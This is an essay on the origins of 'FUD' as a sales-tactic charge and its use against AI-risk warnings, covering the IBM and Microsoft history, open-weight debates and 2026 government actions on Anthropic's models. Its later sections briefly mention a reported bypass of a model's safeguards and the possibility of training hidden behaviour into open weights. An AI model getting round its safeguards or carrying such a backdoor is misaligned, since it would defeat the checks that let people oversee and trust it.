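# "FUD" as a charge against warnings about AI risk

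## The sales tactic that gave FUD its name

FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", is the computer industry's name for a sales tactic in which a company keeps customers from buying a rival's product by making them afraid of what might happen if they do. The word later spread to any disinformation that a business uses to compete. Since about 2023, some defenders of freely downloadable AI models, and some other critics, have used it against people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Anyone who calls a warning FUD is making a claim about the speaker's motive, and usually also claiming that the warning hurts a competitor and that it is false or inflated. In the computer industry's history, these three claims were not always true of the same warning.

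### Amdahl's complaint

The phrase is older than the industry. It was in print by 1920, in a book of religious controversy, where it described a state of mind. The abbreviation appears in October 1975 in *Clothes*, an American trade magazine, where it means a feeling that customer and salesperson share and that spoils the greeting between them, not a tactic that one uses against the other.

The competitive sense comes from Gene Amdahl, who had been chief architect of IBM's System/360 mainframes, the large computers on which big organisations ran their records. Amdahl left IBM in 1970 and founded a company to sell machines that could run IBM's software and use its disk drives and printers. He defined FUD as "the fear, uncertainty, and doubt that IBM sales people instill" in customers who are thinking of buying from his company. The definition appears in *FUD*, an entry in the Jargon File,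 a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric S. Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate. The entry gives no year for the remark, but other accounts put it in 1975, when Amdahl's company delivered its first computer.

That first computer, the 470V/6, ran about twice as fast as IBM's comparable model, cost about the same and took up a third of the floor space. An IBM salesman would have done better to talk about the future than about speed. In Raymond's description, the pitch was that good things would come to customers who stayed with IBM, while "Dark Shadows" hung over everyone else's equipment.

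### How the tactic works

The tactic relied on a buyer who could not judge the product. A manager choosing a mainframe could compare prices, but could not tell which of two machines would still be running the payroll in eight years, or whether the smaller supplier would still exist. The IBM salesman would hint that it might not, or that the next release of IBM's software might not run on the other machine. A hint was enough because the manager had no way to find out whether it was true.

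The seller then makes the risk personal. In *Keeping computing's FUD factor at bay* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1998), James Turner recalled the line that IBM's salesmen used: "No one was ever fired for buying IBM." The line is about the buyer's career rather than the computers. The company keeps most of the savings from a cheaper machine, but the manager takes the blame if it fails, so even a small chance of failure can outweigh a large discount. Turner adds that one vendor's computers could not then communicate with another's, so a customer was stuck with a bad choice.

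Finally, there has to be a safe default. Frightened customers don't need to work out whether the fear is justified, because they can avoid the risk by buying from the incumbent, and the incumbent never has to show that its product is better.

Vagueness helps the seller. If a salesman says that a rival's machine loses data under a particular load, the rival can run the test in front of the customer or fix the fault, but nobody can test the claim that "there may be problems later". The buyer fills in the details, probably with whatever they most dread, and the seller has said nothing that a court could find false. The doubt may even have some basis. IBM at first refused to service its own equipment when customers attached it to Amdahl's computers, so IBM had given customers a real reason for the worry about support that it encouraged.

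### DR DOS and the error that was not an error

According to *FUD*, people increasingly associated the word with Microsoft after 1990. Much of the evidence about what the company did comes from a lawsuit over DR DOS, an operating system that Digital Research sold in competition with Microsoft's MS-DOS. Windows was not yet a complete operating system and needed a DOS underneath it, so Microsoft sold both the program many people wanted to run and one of the products they could run it on.

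In *Caldera, Inc. v Microsoft Corp*, Judge Benson (1999) quoted at length from Microsoft's internal e-mail. DR DOS 5.0 came out in July 1990 to good reviews, and DR DOS soon had about six percent of the world market. A Microsoft employee who tried it told a manager that it ran Windows and every DOS program the employee knew. In September 1991, with IBM about to back the next version, the executive Brad Silverberg wrote that DR DOS had trouble running Windows and would presumably have more trouble later. Jim Allchin, another executive, replied, "You should make sure it has problems in the future," and added a smiley. Another internal message shows why vagueness works. It described the aim as a reputation for incompatibility, "so people will make judgments against it without knowing details or fa[c]ts."

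From December 1991, some beta versions of Windows 3.1 contained hidden code that checked whether they were running on Microsoft's own DOS. Programmers now call it the AARD code, after initials inside it. If the DOS was not Microsoft's, the code displayed a numbered "non-fatal error" message with instructions to contact beta support and a choice to quit or continue. Caldera, which later sued Microsoft, argued that no error had occurred and that the code had merely detected another company's DOS. One of these betas went to more than 12,000 sites.

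David Cole, who managed Windows development, asked Silverberg what a user was supposed to do on seeing a warning of this kind. Silverberg replied that the user should "feel uncomfortable, and when he has bugs, suspect that the problem is dr-dos". The user would then buy MS-DOS, or decide not to take the risk with the other machines in the office. This was the same tactic as the old IBM pitch, but with a software warning in place of a salesman.

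Outsiders did work out what the code did. Chappell (1999), in *The AARD Code*, dates his own analysis to 17 April 1992 and says that it took hours, not days. He also found that some programs in the finished Windows 3.1, which had gone on sale that month, still ran the test but no longer displayed the message. (Chappell declares an interest: Caldera indirectly paid for his help in 1999, though not on this code.)

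Parts of Microsoft's defence are reasonable. In a statement on its court motions, Microsoft (1999) pointed out that the message appeared only in a beta, that testers could continue past it, and that it did not mention any operating system. The last point also counts against Microsoft, since a message that named the cause would have been easier to check. The company maintained, correctly, that DR DOS was not fully compatible with Windows 3.1. One fault made Windows malfunction on DR DOS until Digital Research corrected it, shortly after the release, by changing two bytes. The warning of incompatibility was therefore partly accurate, but Microsoft had contributed to the problem by refusing Digital Research access to the beta the previous August, which kept it from finding such faults earlier.

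Microsoft went further and defended the tactic by name, describing FUD as raising "issues of fact" about a competitor's product and calling it "a lawful and appropriate sales tactic". Raymond, by contrast, defines FUD as disinformation. Amdahl's original wording falls between the two, because it describes the effect on the customer's mind and leaves open whether the seller lies. Microsoft's marketing staff, for instance, had instructions to tell customers that the company tested Windows only on operating systems it supported, so there was no knowing what would work in future. That could be true and still make customers wary of a competing operating system.

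No court decided the matter. Caldera had bought DR DOS, along with the right to sue, in July 1996 from Novell, which had earlier absorbed Digital Research. In November 1999 Benson refused to dismiss the claims. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting dismissal, so Benson ruled only that a reasonable jury could conclude that Microsoft inserted the AARD code to make DR DOS look incompatible. Benson also thought that Caldera had little evidence of product disparagement as a separate legal wrong. Microsoft settled in January 2000, before trial. The analyst report *Caldera Lawsuit Settled* (Directions on Microsoft, 2000) put the payment at about $275 million and noted that Microsoft admitted no wrongdoing. The exact sum, $280 million, became public only in November 2009, when Microsoft disclosed it in court papers for a different case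 (Microsoft, 2009).

It is harder to say how much damage the FUD did on its own. One corporate customer that turned down DR DOS 6.0 told Digital Research that the most important factor was the company's rift with Microsoft over the beta, so Digital Research lost at least some business because of the doubts. But Caldera itself argued that Microsoft's most effective single tactic was a licence under which computer makers paid a royalty on every machine they shipped, whichever DOS was on it. A manufacturer that had already paid for MS-DOS had little reason to buy a second system, however much it trusted DR DOS.

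The accusers had commercial interests too. Amdahl was selling against IBM, and Caldera stood to collect damages. Novell had a grievance about rumours of incompatibility, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland found in *Novell, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2010) that the company had chosen to obscure its role in the Caldera suit. Novell apparently feared that customers would think its office software was incompatible with Windows 95.

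### Open source inherits the word

Developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, expected it to be the next target. Raymond's *The Halloween Documents* recounts how an anonymous source leaked a confidential Microsoft strategy paper to him in late October 1998. He annotated it over the Halloween weekend and gave it to the press. Vinod Valloppillil, a program manager at Microsoft, had written the paper that August. Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine but called it an engineering study, not company policy.

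People often quote the memo as saying that open-source software is credible in the long term and FUD tactics cannot be used against it. Raymond made that line by joining two passages of Valloppillil's memo for a list of key quotes at the top of *Halloween Document I* (1998). In the memo, Valloppillil first gives a definition, "loosely applied" to software, under which a product is "long-term credible if FUD tactics can not be used to combat it". He then says in a separate heading that open-source software meets the test. The combined line is fair to his meaning but leaves out his reasoning.

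Valloppillil thought that the core of software FUD was the "evolutionary dead-end", the fear of depending on a product that its maker will abandon. A commercial program such as the word processor WordPerfect can vanish with its owner. That fear did not apply to the web server Apache, because copies of its source code sat in potentially millions of places, and one customer explained that a developer or two could maintain it indefinitely. The New York Times, in a report that Slashdot's *When Linux Spooked Microsoft* reprints, said that the memo warned against relying on FUD, which it called a traditional Microsoft marketing strategy. Valloppillil's own proposals tended towards extending the internet's shared technical standards with features that Microsoft controlled, and this alarmed Raymond most.

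Microsoft could still raise other fears, though. Valloppillil himself asked whom a customer could sue if the next version of Linux, the leading open-source operating system, broke some commitment. In a second leaked memo, he and Josh Cohen wrote that the effect of patents and copyright against Linux "remains to be investigated".

In 2003 the SCO Group tried something similar when it sued IBM, which by then supported Linux, and claimed proprietary control over Linux. Having the source code does not help a customer who is unsure of the legal right to use it, and few customers could judge a dispute about who had written which lines. IBM's counterclaim accused SCO of spreading "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", the term Amdahl had coined to describe IBM's own tactics. SCO's lawyers linked to the Jargon File's definition of FUD in a court memorandum, and Raymond responded by adding a note to the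 entry that calls SCO "a nest of liars and thieves". Raymond was a partisan, and his note is better evidence of how open-source programmers felt than of what SCO's lawyers knew to be false. Many of those programmers came away with a lasting suspicion of any established company that says freely available code is dangerous.

### The terms of the AI dispute

In the argument about AI, the nearest thing to open-source software is an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because many developers publish the weights without the data or code that produced them. Users can reach a *closed model* only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The permanence that Valloppillil saw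 in source code also applies to weights, because nobody can withdraw them once enough people have copies. This reassures customers who fear being abandoned but worries people who think the model is dangerous.

Most of the warnings are about existential risk or misuse risk. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. *Misuse risk* is the risk that people use AI to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or with biological weapons. A person can take either risk seriously while doubting the other.

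IBM's salesmen had to frighten customers one at a time. A company that persuades a legislature does not need to persuade customers, because a law can keep a rival's product off the market whatever buyers think of it. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry or company shapes rules to serve itself, often by burdening its rivals.

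## How the charge is made against AI warnings

Applied to AI, the three claims in a charge of FUD are that the danger is imaginary or inflated (truth), that the people who warn stand to gain (motive), and that the resulting rules would shut out open-weight models (effect). Critics often combine these claims, but a person can hold one without the others, and each needs different evidence. Experiments can help test the claim about truth by showing whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon. Establishing motive takes something like the e-mails that exposed Microsoft's executives. The effect depends on how a rule is worded and who can afford to comply with it.

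Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that regulation which centralises power in the name of safety risks rolling back the gains of the Enlightenment. He preferred rules for high-risk uses of AI. His argument is about the effects of regulation and does not depend on whether the people who want stricter rules are sincere.

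Two months earlier, Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, had alleged a motive with nearly the opposite effect. Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, accused Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of talking about superintelligence to distract governments from ordinary product regulation while asking them to protect OpenAI's market. Bryson cited a proposal by Altman and two co-authors to let companies and open-source projects build models "below a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Bryson read this as an attempt to escape regulation, but a defender of open models could read it as a concession. So critics who agree that the companies are being cynical may still disagree about whether they want more rules or fewer.

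### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, offered a theory of how sincere warnings could serve a commercial interest. He based the theory on the history of alcohol prohibition in the United States. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it because it shut down legal sellers. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the analogy comes from the economic historian Bruce Yandle.

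In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who believe in existential risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from startups and open-source competition. The two groups don't need to conspire. The Baptists supply the moral case for a law, and the bootleggers see to it that the law suits them. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and after which the biggest banks grew bigger. (That they grew after the law does not prove that they grew because of it.)

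Andreessen accepts that, under this theory, the Baptists can be right and still give cover to profiteers. He writes that it is not enough to impugn people's motives, so he argues separately that the warnings are false. He argues that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, and it is not alive. He also asks what observation would falsify the prediction, and complains that believers mostly reply that nobody can prove it won't happen.

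Andreessen is less careful about who counts as a bootlegger. He writes that anyone with a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" probably qualifies, including people at universities and think tanks. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of Andreessen's supporting links and found Stanford researchers who had studied AI's benefits as well as its dangers. A salary is also a much weaker interest than a protected market, and people who argue that AI is safe draw salaries too. The theory applies equally to the campaign against regulation, which also has believers and investors, including Andreessen.

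His firm has kept up the argument. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) wrote of groups that advocate for AI regulation: "Their primary tool? Fear." He described both idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share, and said the groups' backers often have an interest in slowing competition. He did not name any backers or show what they had gained.

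### The exchange of October 2023

The best-known accusation came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At first he argued that the warnings were false. In April 2023 he called the idea that a superintelligent system would doom humanity the minute someone switched it on "preposterously stupid". By the autumn he was also writing about the motives behind the warnings, though he did not always allege the same one. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he warned of "regulatory capture" but blamed the leading companies' calls for regulation on a "superiority complex", which generally implies that they believed what they were saying.

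The physicist Max Tegmark wrote that nobody could refute the arguments for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied on 29 October, a few days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, that the people "doing massive corporate lobbying" were Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and that they were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". If the "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI", which he considered a catastrophe. He also expected regulation to wipe out open-source AI.

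LeCun did not accuse everyone who warned about AI of the same thing. According to DailyAI, which collected the posts, he told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists, and two days later he wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies to protect their business. This is the role Andreessen gave to his "Baptists". The same day, however, LeCun congratulated one big technology company on releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk", which suggests that he thought others were lying. The company was presumably Meta, his employer, which was giving away its LLaMA models and stood to lose from the rules he opposed.

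Hassabis answered on 31 October in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago reproduced as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. He disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He listed the risks that worried him: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and, in the longer term, the difficulty of controlling an AI as capable as a human. He said it was better to start discussing rules now than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

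This addresses the truth of the warnings and the motive behind them, but hardly their effect. Hassabis described misuse as a question about "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". For anyone who wants to limit misuse by limiting access, open-weight models are the first obstacle. LeCun could have accepted that Hassabis was entirely sincere and still kept his main objection.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar accusation in the same week. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reports that he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He added that lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon. According to Hogg (2023) in Fortune, Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he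 could speak freely about the existential threat, and he called his departure a data point that did not fit "this conspiracy theory". That is a good defense of Hinton himself, but it does not clear the companies Ng had accused.

Ng has since become more careful about attributing motives to individuals. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter published in The Batch during the debate over SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety law, he listed several incentives for fearmongering. Companies could burden their competitors, impress investors, attract attention, pose as saviours or sell help in complying with new rules. He also wrote that people could become alarmist without planning to, because praise for a mild warning encourages a stronger one, after which it is awkward to back down. But he conceded that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess", and said he preferred to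 argue about what a policy would do.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter, Ng still accused big AI companies of talking up the dangers of AI in order to stop competitors from giving open-source models away. In the same letter, he said he respected people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them.

### Linux and the printing press

Jeffries's *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* compares warnings about AI to the case made against Linux in the 1990s. Jeffries recalls working at Red Hat, a company that sold Linux, and hearing from system administrators that only proprietary systems could be safe and that Linux was a hobbyists' free-for-all. He calls this "the same pitch proprietary AI companies and AI doomers are hawking now." Those administrators were wrong. Linux now runs every major cloud, and Microsoft, whose leaders had called it a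 cancer, depends on it for most of its own cloud business.

Jeffries makes all three claims, but against different people. He thinks most opponents of open-source AI are "well intentioned extremists", and accuses only some companies of wanting licences in order to keep out competitors. He disputes the warnings' truth because, he says, the percentages people give for the chance of extinction don't come from a statistical model. He also argues for open source, saying that outsiders find and fix flaws in software they can inspect, and that this is why governments rely on published encryption methods.

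The Linux comparison is weaker when we consider who bears the loss. A company that regretted choosing Linux would have had to live with its own broken servers, so customers' experience was a fair test of the warnings, and Linux passed. Warnings about AI misuse concern harm to people who never chose to use the model, so the satisfaction of millions of users is little evidence of what one malicious user could do with it. Linux's record is a reason to distrust companies that call free software dangerous, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular AI model is dangerous.

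LeCun returned to the theme at the United Nations in June 2026. By then he had left Meta, founded the company AMI Labs and started Project Tapestry, an international effort to train a shared open model. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that people who wanted to restrict access to AI because of cyberattacks or bioweapon recipes had "very, very widely overstated" the danger. He compared restricting AI to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century and called it "akin to medieval obscurantism". He also argued that democracy and cultural diversity would suffer if a handful of companies in the United States and China supplied everyone's information.

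The speech made the truth and effect claims but named nobody as a profiteer, and LeCun mentioned that he disagreed with some of his friends on the matter. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, added a motive claim that LeCun had not made, introducing a transcript of the speech by saying that fears were overblown, "probably to ensure that regulation destroys legitimate Open Source AI alternatives". LeCun also gave no evidence that the cyber and biological risks were small. The printing-press analogy assumes that a model only passes on knowledge, which is the point in dispute if it can also help to carry out an attack.

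### Who has used the word "FUD"

LeCun spoke of fearmongering, Andreessen of bootleggers and Ng of propaganda. Explicit uses of "FUD" against warnings about AI are scattered, and it is not clear who first used it this way. A 2018 Red Hat post uses the word in an AI setting, but with its older meaning. The writer was at a talk on deep learning in Singapore when the speaker began what sounded like a "full-tilt FUD" rant about open source. A closer example is ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, a profile from his years at Meta, in which the journalist calls him "an open source fan and FUD skeptic".

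In December 2025, a blogger called Jason used "FUD" as an accusation in *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs*, a post on fromjason.xyz. He attacked Green, a popular science broadcaster, for a friendly interview with Nate Soares, co-author of a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He also attacked a video of Green's that Control AI, a campaign group, had financed. Jason called FUD "Silicon Valley's most tried-and-true method for killing open-source projects". He regards the extinction threat as a ghost story that distracts from real harms, and believes that AI companies profit from it. He says that Control AI wants licences, which he expects would end open-source AI.

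Jason's evidence for a link between the companies and the campaigners is weaker. He suspects Control AI of speaking for the industry but admits he could not find out who funds it. He also leaves open whether Green knew he was helping the companies, so on Jason's account a sincere person can spread FUD that someone else started.

The term "FUD" appeared at least twice in June 2026. The financial blog ZeroHedge used it in a headline, and Kherroubi Garcia (2026) based an argument on it, starting from Amdahl and IBM, in *Tech Futures*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Kherroubi Garcia is an AI-ethics critic who distrusts the large companies' entire account of their technology, so his complaint is much broader than that of programmers who want to keep their models.

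### How far the old tactic fits

IBM's salesmen all sold the same product. Some people who warn about AI run companies that sell it, but others are academics or work for non-profits, and some of those want the companies to stop. Kherroubi Garcia quotes the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 as an example of FUD, yet that letter called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause would have delayed OpenAI's next model.

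The audience is also different, since warnings about AI are mostly meant for legislators and the public. Most of these people can judge the technology no better than IBM's customers could, and in that respect the old tactic could work on them.

Some of the warnings are also vague enough to fit the charge. Jason complains that the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that researchers and company heads signed in 2023, puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without explaining how it would happen or how soon. Nobody can run a test to refute that. Warnings about misuse can be much more definite. Experts can check a claim that a particular model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen by examining the instructions, and if the claim is false, it is an ordinary falsehood rather than FUD.

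IBM offered its own products as the remedy, whereas people who warn about AI risk propose a pause or licensing. Licensing could still steer customers to the largest companies if only those companies can meet its conditions.

The biggest mismatch between IBM's sales tactics and AI companies' warnings is that AI companies warn about their own products, while IBM's salesmen did not warn customers about IBM's own mainframes. OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared malicious use, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for not releasing Claude Mythos Preview generally in April 2026.

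Kherroubi Garcia answers that the tactic "has evolved once again". In his history, it first changed into vapourware, announcing a future product so that customers put off buying a rival's existing one. Now, he says, companies stress the danger of their own products to show that the innovator is "the only entity that can be trusted" to design them safely and even to regulate them. But vapourware is still aimed at a rival, and a warning about one's own product need not be. If FUD doesn't require a rival, the term covers any frightening statement that benefits the company making it. He also tells readers not to see the companies' warnings "as anything but a way to manufacture public trust", a rule that would prevent any company's warning from counting as honest.

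Critics disagree about whether AI companies are continuing the tobacco industry's tactics. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that they do something "radically different" when they flood the debate with possible future risks. Tobacco companies spread doubt about whether their product was dangerous. Their executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research.

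Kherroubi Garcia describes something closer to self-promotion than to blocking rivals, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Self-promotion succeeds as soon as investors conclude that a model dangerous enough to frighten its makers must be worth a lot of money, even if no law passes. A company that wants to block open models gains only if a rule passes and restricts those models more than its own. One would test the first charge by looking at investors and customers, and the second by looking at the company's lobbying and the text of the rule.

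In *Dear AI Companies*, written in June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes the first charge without the second. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI version "doom trolling" and argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building at once, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of shareholders. The companies would reject both conclusions, because they say that less careful developers would go ahead without them. Newport treats this as a pretence, and his argument holds only if he is right.

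### OpenAI's warning about DeepSeek

OpenAI's proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, submitted on 13 March 2025, match Amdahl's complaint much more closely. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently released R1, an open-weight model that did well at reasoning tasks. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He compared it to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them.

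Here a seller was casting doubt on a competitor's free product. The main fear was of something that might happen later, which few officials could have ruled out by examining the model. Lehane said openly that he wanted American diplomacy to "maximally expand democratic AI systems' market share" in friendly countries. He listed a ban on Chinese-produced equipment and models that "violate user privacy and create security risks" among the security rules those countries might adopt.

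Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that Lehane's word "models" could refer to DeepSeek's online service, its open models or both. The privacy worry is reasonable for the service, since DeepSeek receives what users type and Chinese law can require it to hand over data. A company that runs the downloaded weights on its own isolated computers sends DeepSeek nothing. The worry about manipulation does extend to the weights, because a developer could train a hidden behaviour into them. By using one word for both products, Lehane let a well-founded privacy worry about the service raise suspicion of the weights as well, much as Microsoft let real faults in DR DOS support a general suspicion of it.

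Other parts of the submission were specific enough to check. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud, and cited published tests. Anthropic also warned the government about R1, but The Decoder reports that its filing focused on how readily the model gave information about biological weapons. Anthropic was a competitor too, but outsiders could repeat that kind of test whatever they thought of its motives.

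OpenAI's submission still fits poorly with the claim that companies use warnings of AI doom to suppress open source. Its case against DeepSeek was mostly about China. Lehane called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and wanted open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries. He also asked the federal government to protect American AI companies from state safety laws, giving SB 1047 as an example. OpenAI was asking for lighter regulation of itself and a possible ban on a competitor, and neither request depended on a prediction of human extinction.

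## Whether the warners gain, and whether open models lose

### What a motive can show

Suppose a company would profit if people thought AI was dangerous, and it tells them that it is. How much a listener should discount the warning depends on how likely the company would have been to give it even if AI were not dangerous.

In this example, a listener initially puts the chance that the danger is real at 20%. An expert with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it is not. In 100 such cases, the danger is real in 20, and the expert warns in 18 of them. It is absent in the other 80, and the expert warns in 8 of those. Since 18 of the 26 warnings are right, hearing one raises the chance to about 69%. A company that profits from alarm might warn 95% of the time if the danger is real and 60% if it is not. It would then give 19 true warnings and 48 false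 ones, so hearing one raises the chance only to about 28%. If the company would warn whatever the facts were, the chance would stay at 20%.

Self-interest can therefore make a warning useless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. The chance of danger would fall below 20% only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and a wish to profit from fear wouldn't make it so.

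Interests can also make a warning more credible. A company that loses money by warning might speak up half the time if the danger is real and only 2% of the time if it is not. Its warning would raise the chance that the danger is real to about 86%. So it matters a good deal whether AI companies gain or lose when they warn.

### Who warns and who reassures

In late 2024, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, wrote *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* in Obsolete. He reasoned that if fear of extinction served the big technology companies, their bosses should be spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and most of their leaders either dismissed the danger or did not mention it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes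 most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only serving head of a big technology firm who said outright that AI posed an existential risk.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all of Big Tech is behind the warnings. But critics can narrow the charge to the specialised laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have all said that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun accused only those three in 2023. A large company can also profit from two opposite positions. A reader commenting on Lovely's article quoted a paper that described Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub lobbying to keep open-source AI unregulated, while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open.

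Lovely's second argument does apply to the laboratories. Their leaders talked less about extinction as they had more to sell. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but his September 2024 essay on AI's future did not mention extinction. Lovely attributes the change to investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation, though he allows that people may have changed their minds. The pattern is odd for a business that depends on fear, but it would make sense for a startup that once used fear to attract money and engineers and no longer needed to. The trend did not last, at least for Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who was writing about "nightmare scenarios" in 2026.

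Listeners do not have to rely on company heads. Bengio never went to work for a big technology company, Hinton gave up his job at one, and both warn of extinction. They are much closer to the disinterested expert in the example than to the company, though researchers can become attached to their own predictions. Experts disagree, however. If a second, equally reliable expert had looked independently and not warned, the chance would fall from 69% back to 20%.

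Employees of the laboratories have warned too. On 28 July 2026 some of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to slow AI development deliberately. It had 1,324 signatories on 2 August (Willison, 2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Most of these people presumably earn more if their companies grow quickly, so the petition seems to go against their financial interest. A cynic could reply that a slowdown binding everyone would also keep the leading companies ahead.

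### What caution has cost Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, and that rival models could find them without bypassing any safeguards. Late in June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls on Fable had been lifted too.

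Those two and a half weeks were expensive for a company whose valuation depends on customers around the world, and its own warnings may have contributed. The EFF, a digital-rights group that called the controls arbitrary, noted that Anthropic had added to public anxiety by first calling Mythos too dangerous to release. But a loss is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it and warned anyway, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, which suggests it didn't expect it. Its unpopular choices are better evidence. By its own account, it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, which customers disliked, and set the safeguards so strictly that many users complained.

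The Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic in February was also foreseeable, and the company accepted the risk. This shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but because the dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, it does not show that the company's warnings about catastrophe are sincere.

Critics can also find support in the June statement. Anthropic responded to an alleged danger in its own product by arguing that the capability was already widely available and that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that defenders of open-weight models argue in much the same way. The two cases are not identical, because Anthropic can monitor and patch a closed model. Anthropic also repeated in the statement that the government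 should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent legal process.

The outcome also had some benefits for Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the company promised officials early access to future models and hoped the arrangement would become the basis of rules for the whole industry. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a continuing fight with the government could have disrupted the sale.

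### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and promised to release its weights. On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described a revived effort within the US government to restrict Chinese models. A year earlier, officials had considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence, and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Other officials had stopped those plans because they worried about stifling innovation, but some of those officials had since left.

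David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios reported some evidence for this from a source close to the administration, who said the laboratories "or their allies" came back every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. This is the closest evidence in this dispute to Microsoft's internal e-mails about DR DOS, but it comes from one anonymous source, and Axios did not identify the laboratories or say who counted as an ally.

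Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness".

The industry answered on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories argued that open weights lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let many researchers look for flaws. They admitted that nobody can take back released weights, but said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

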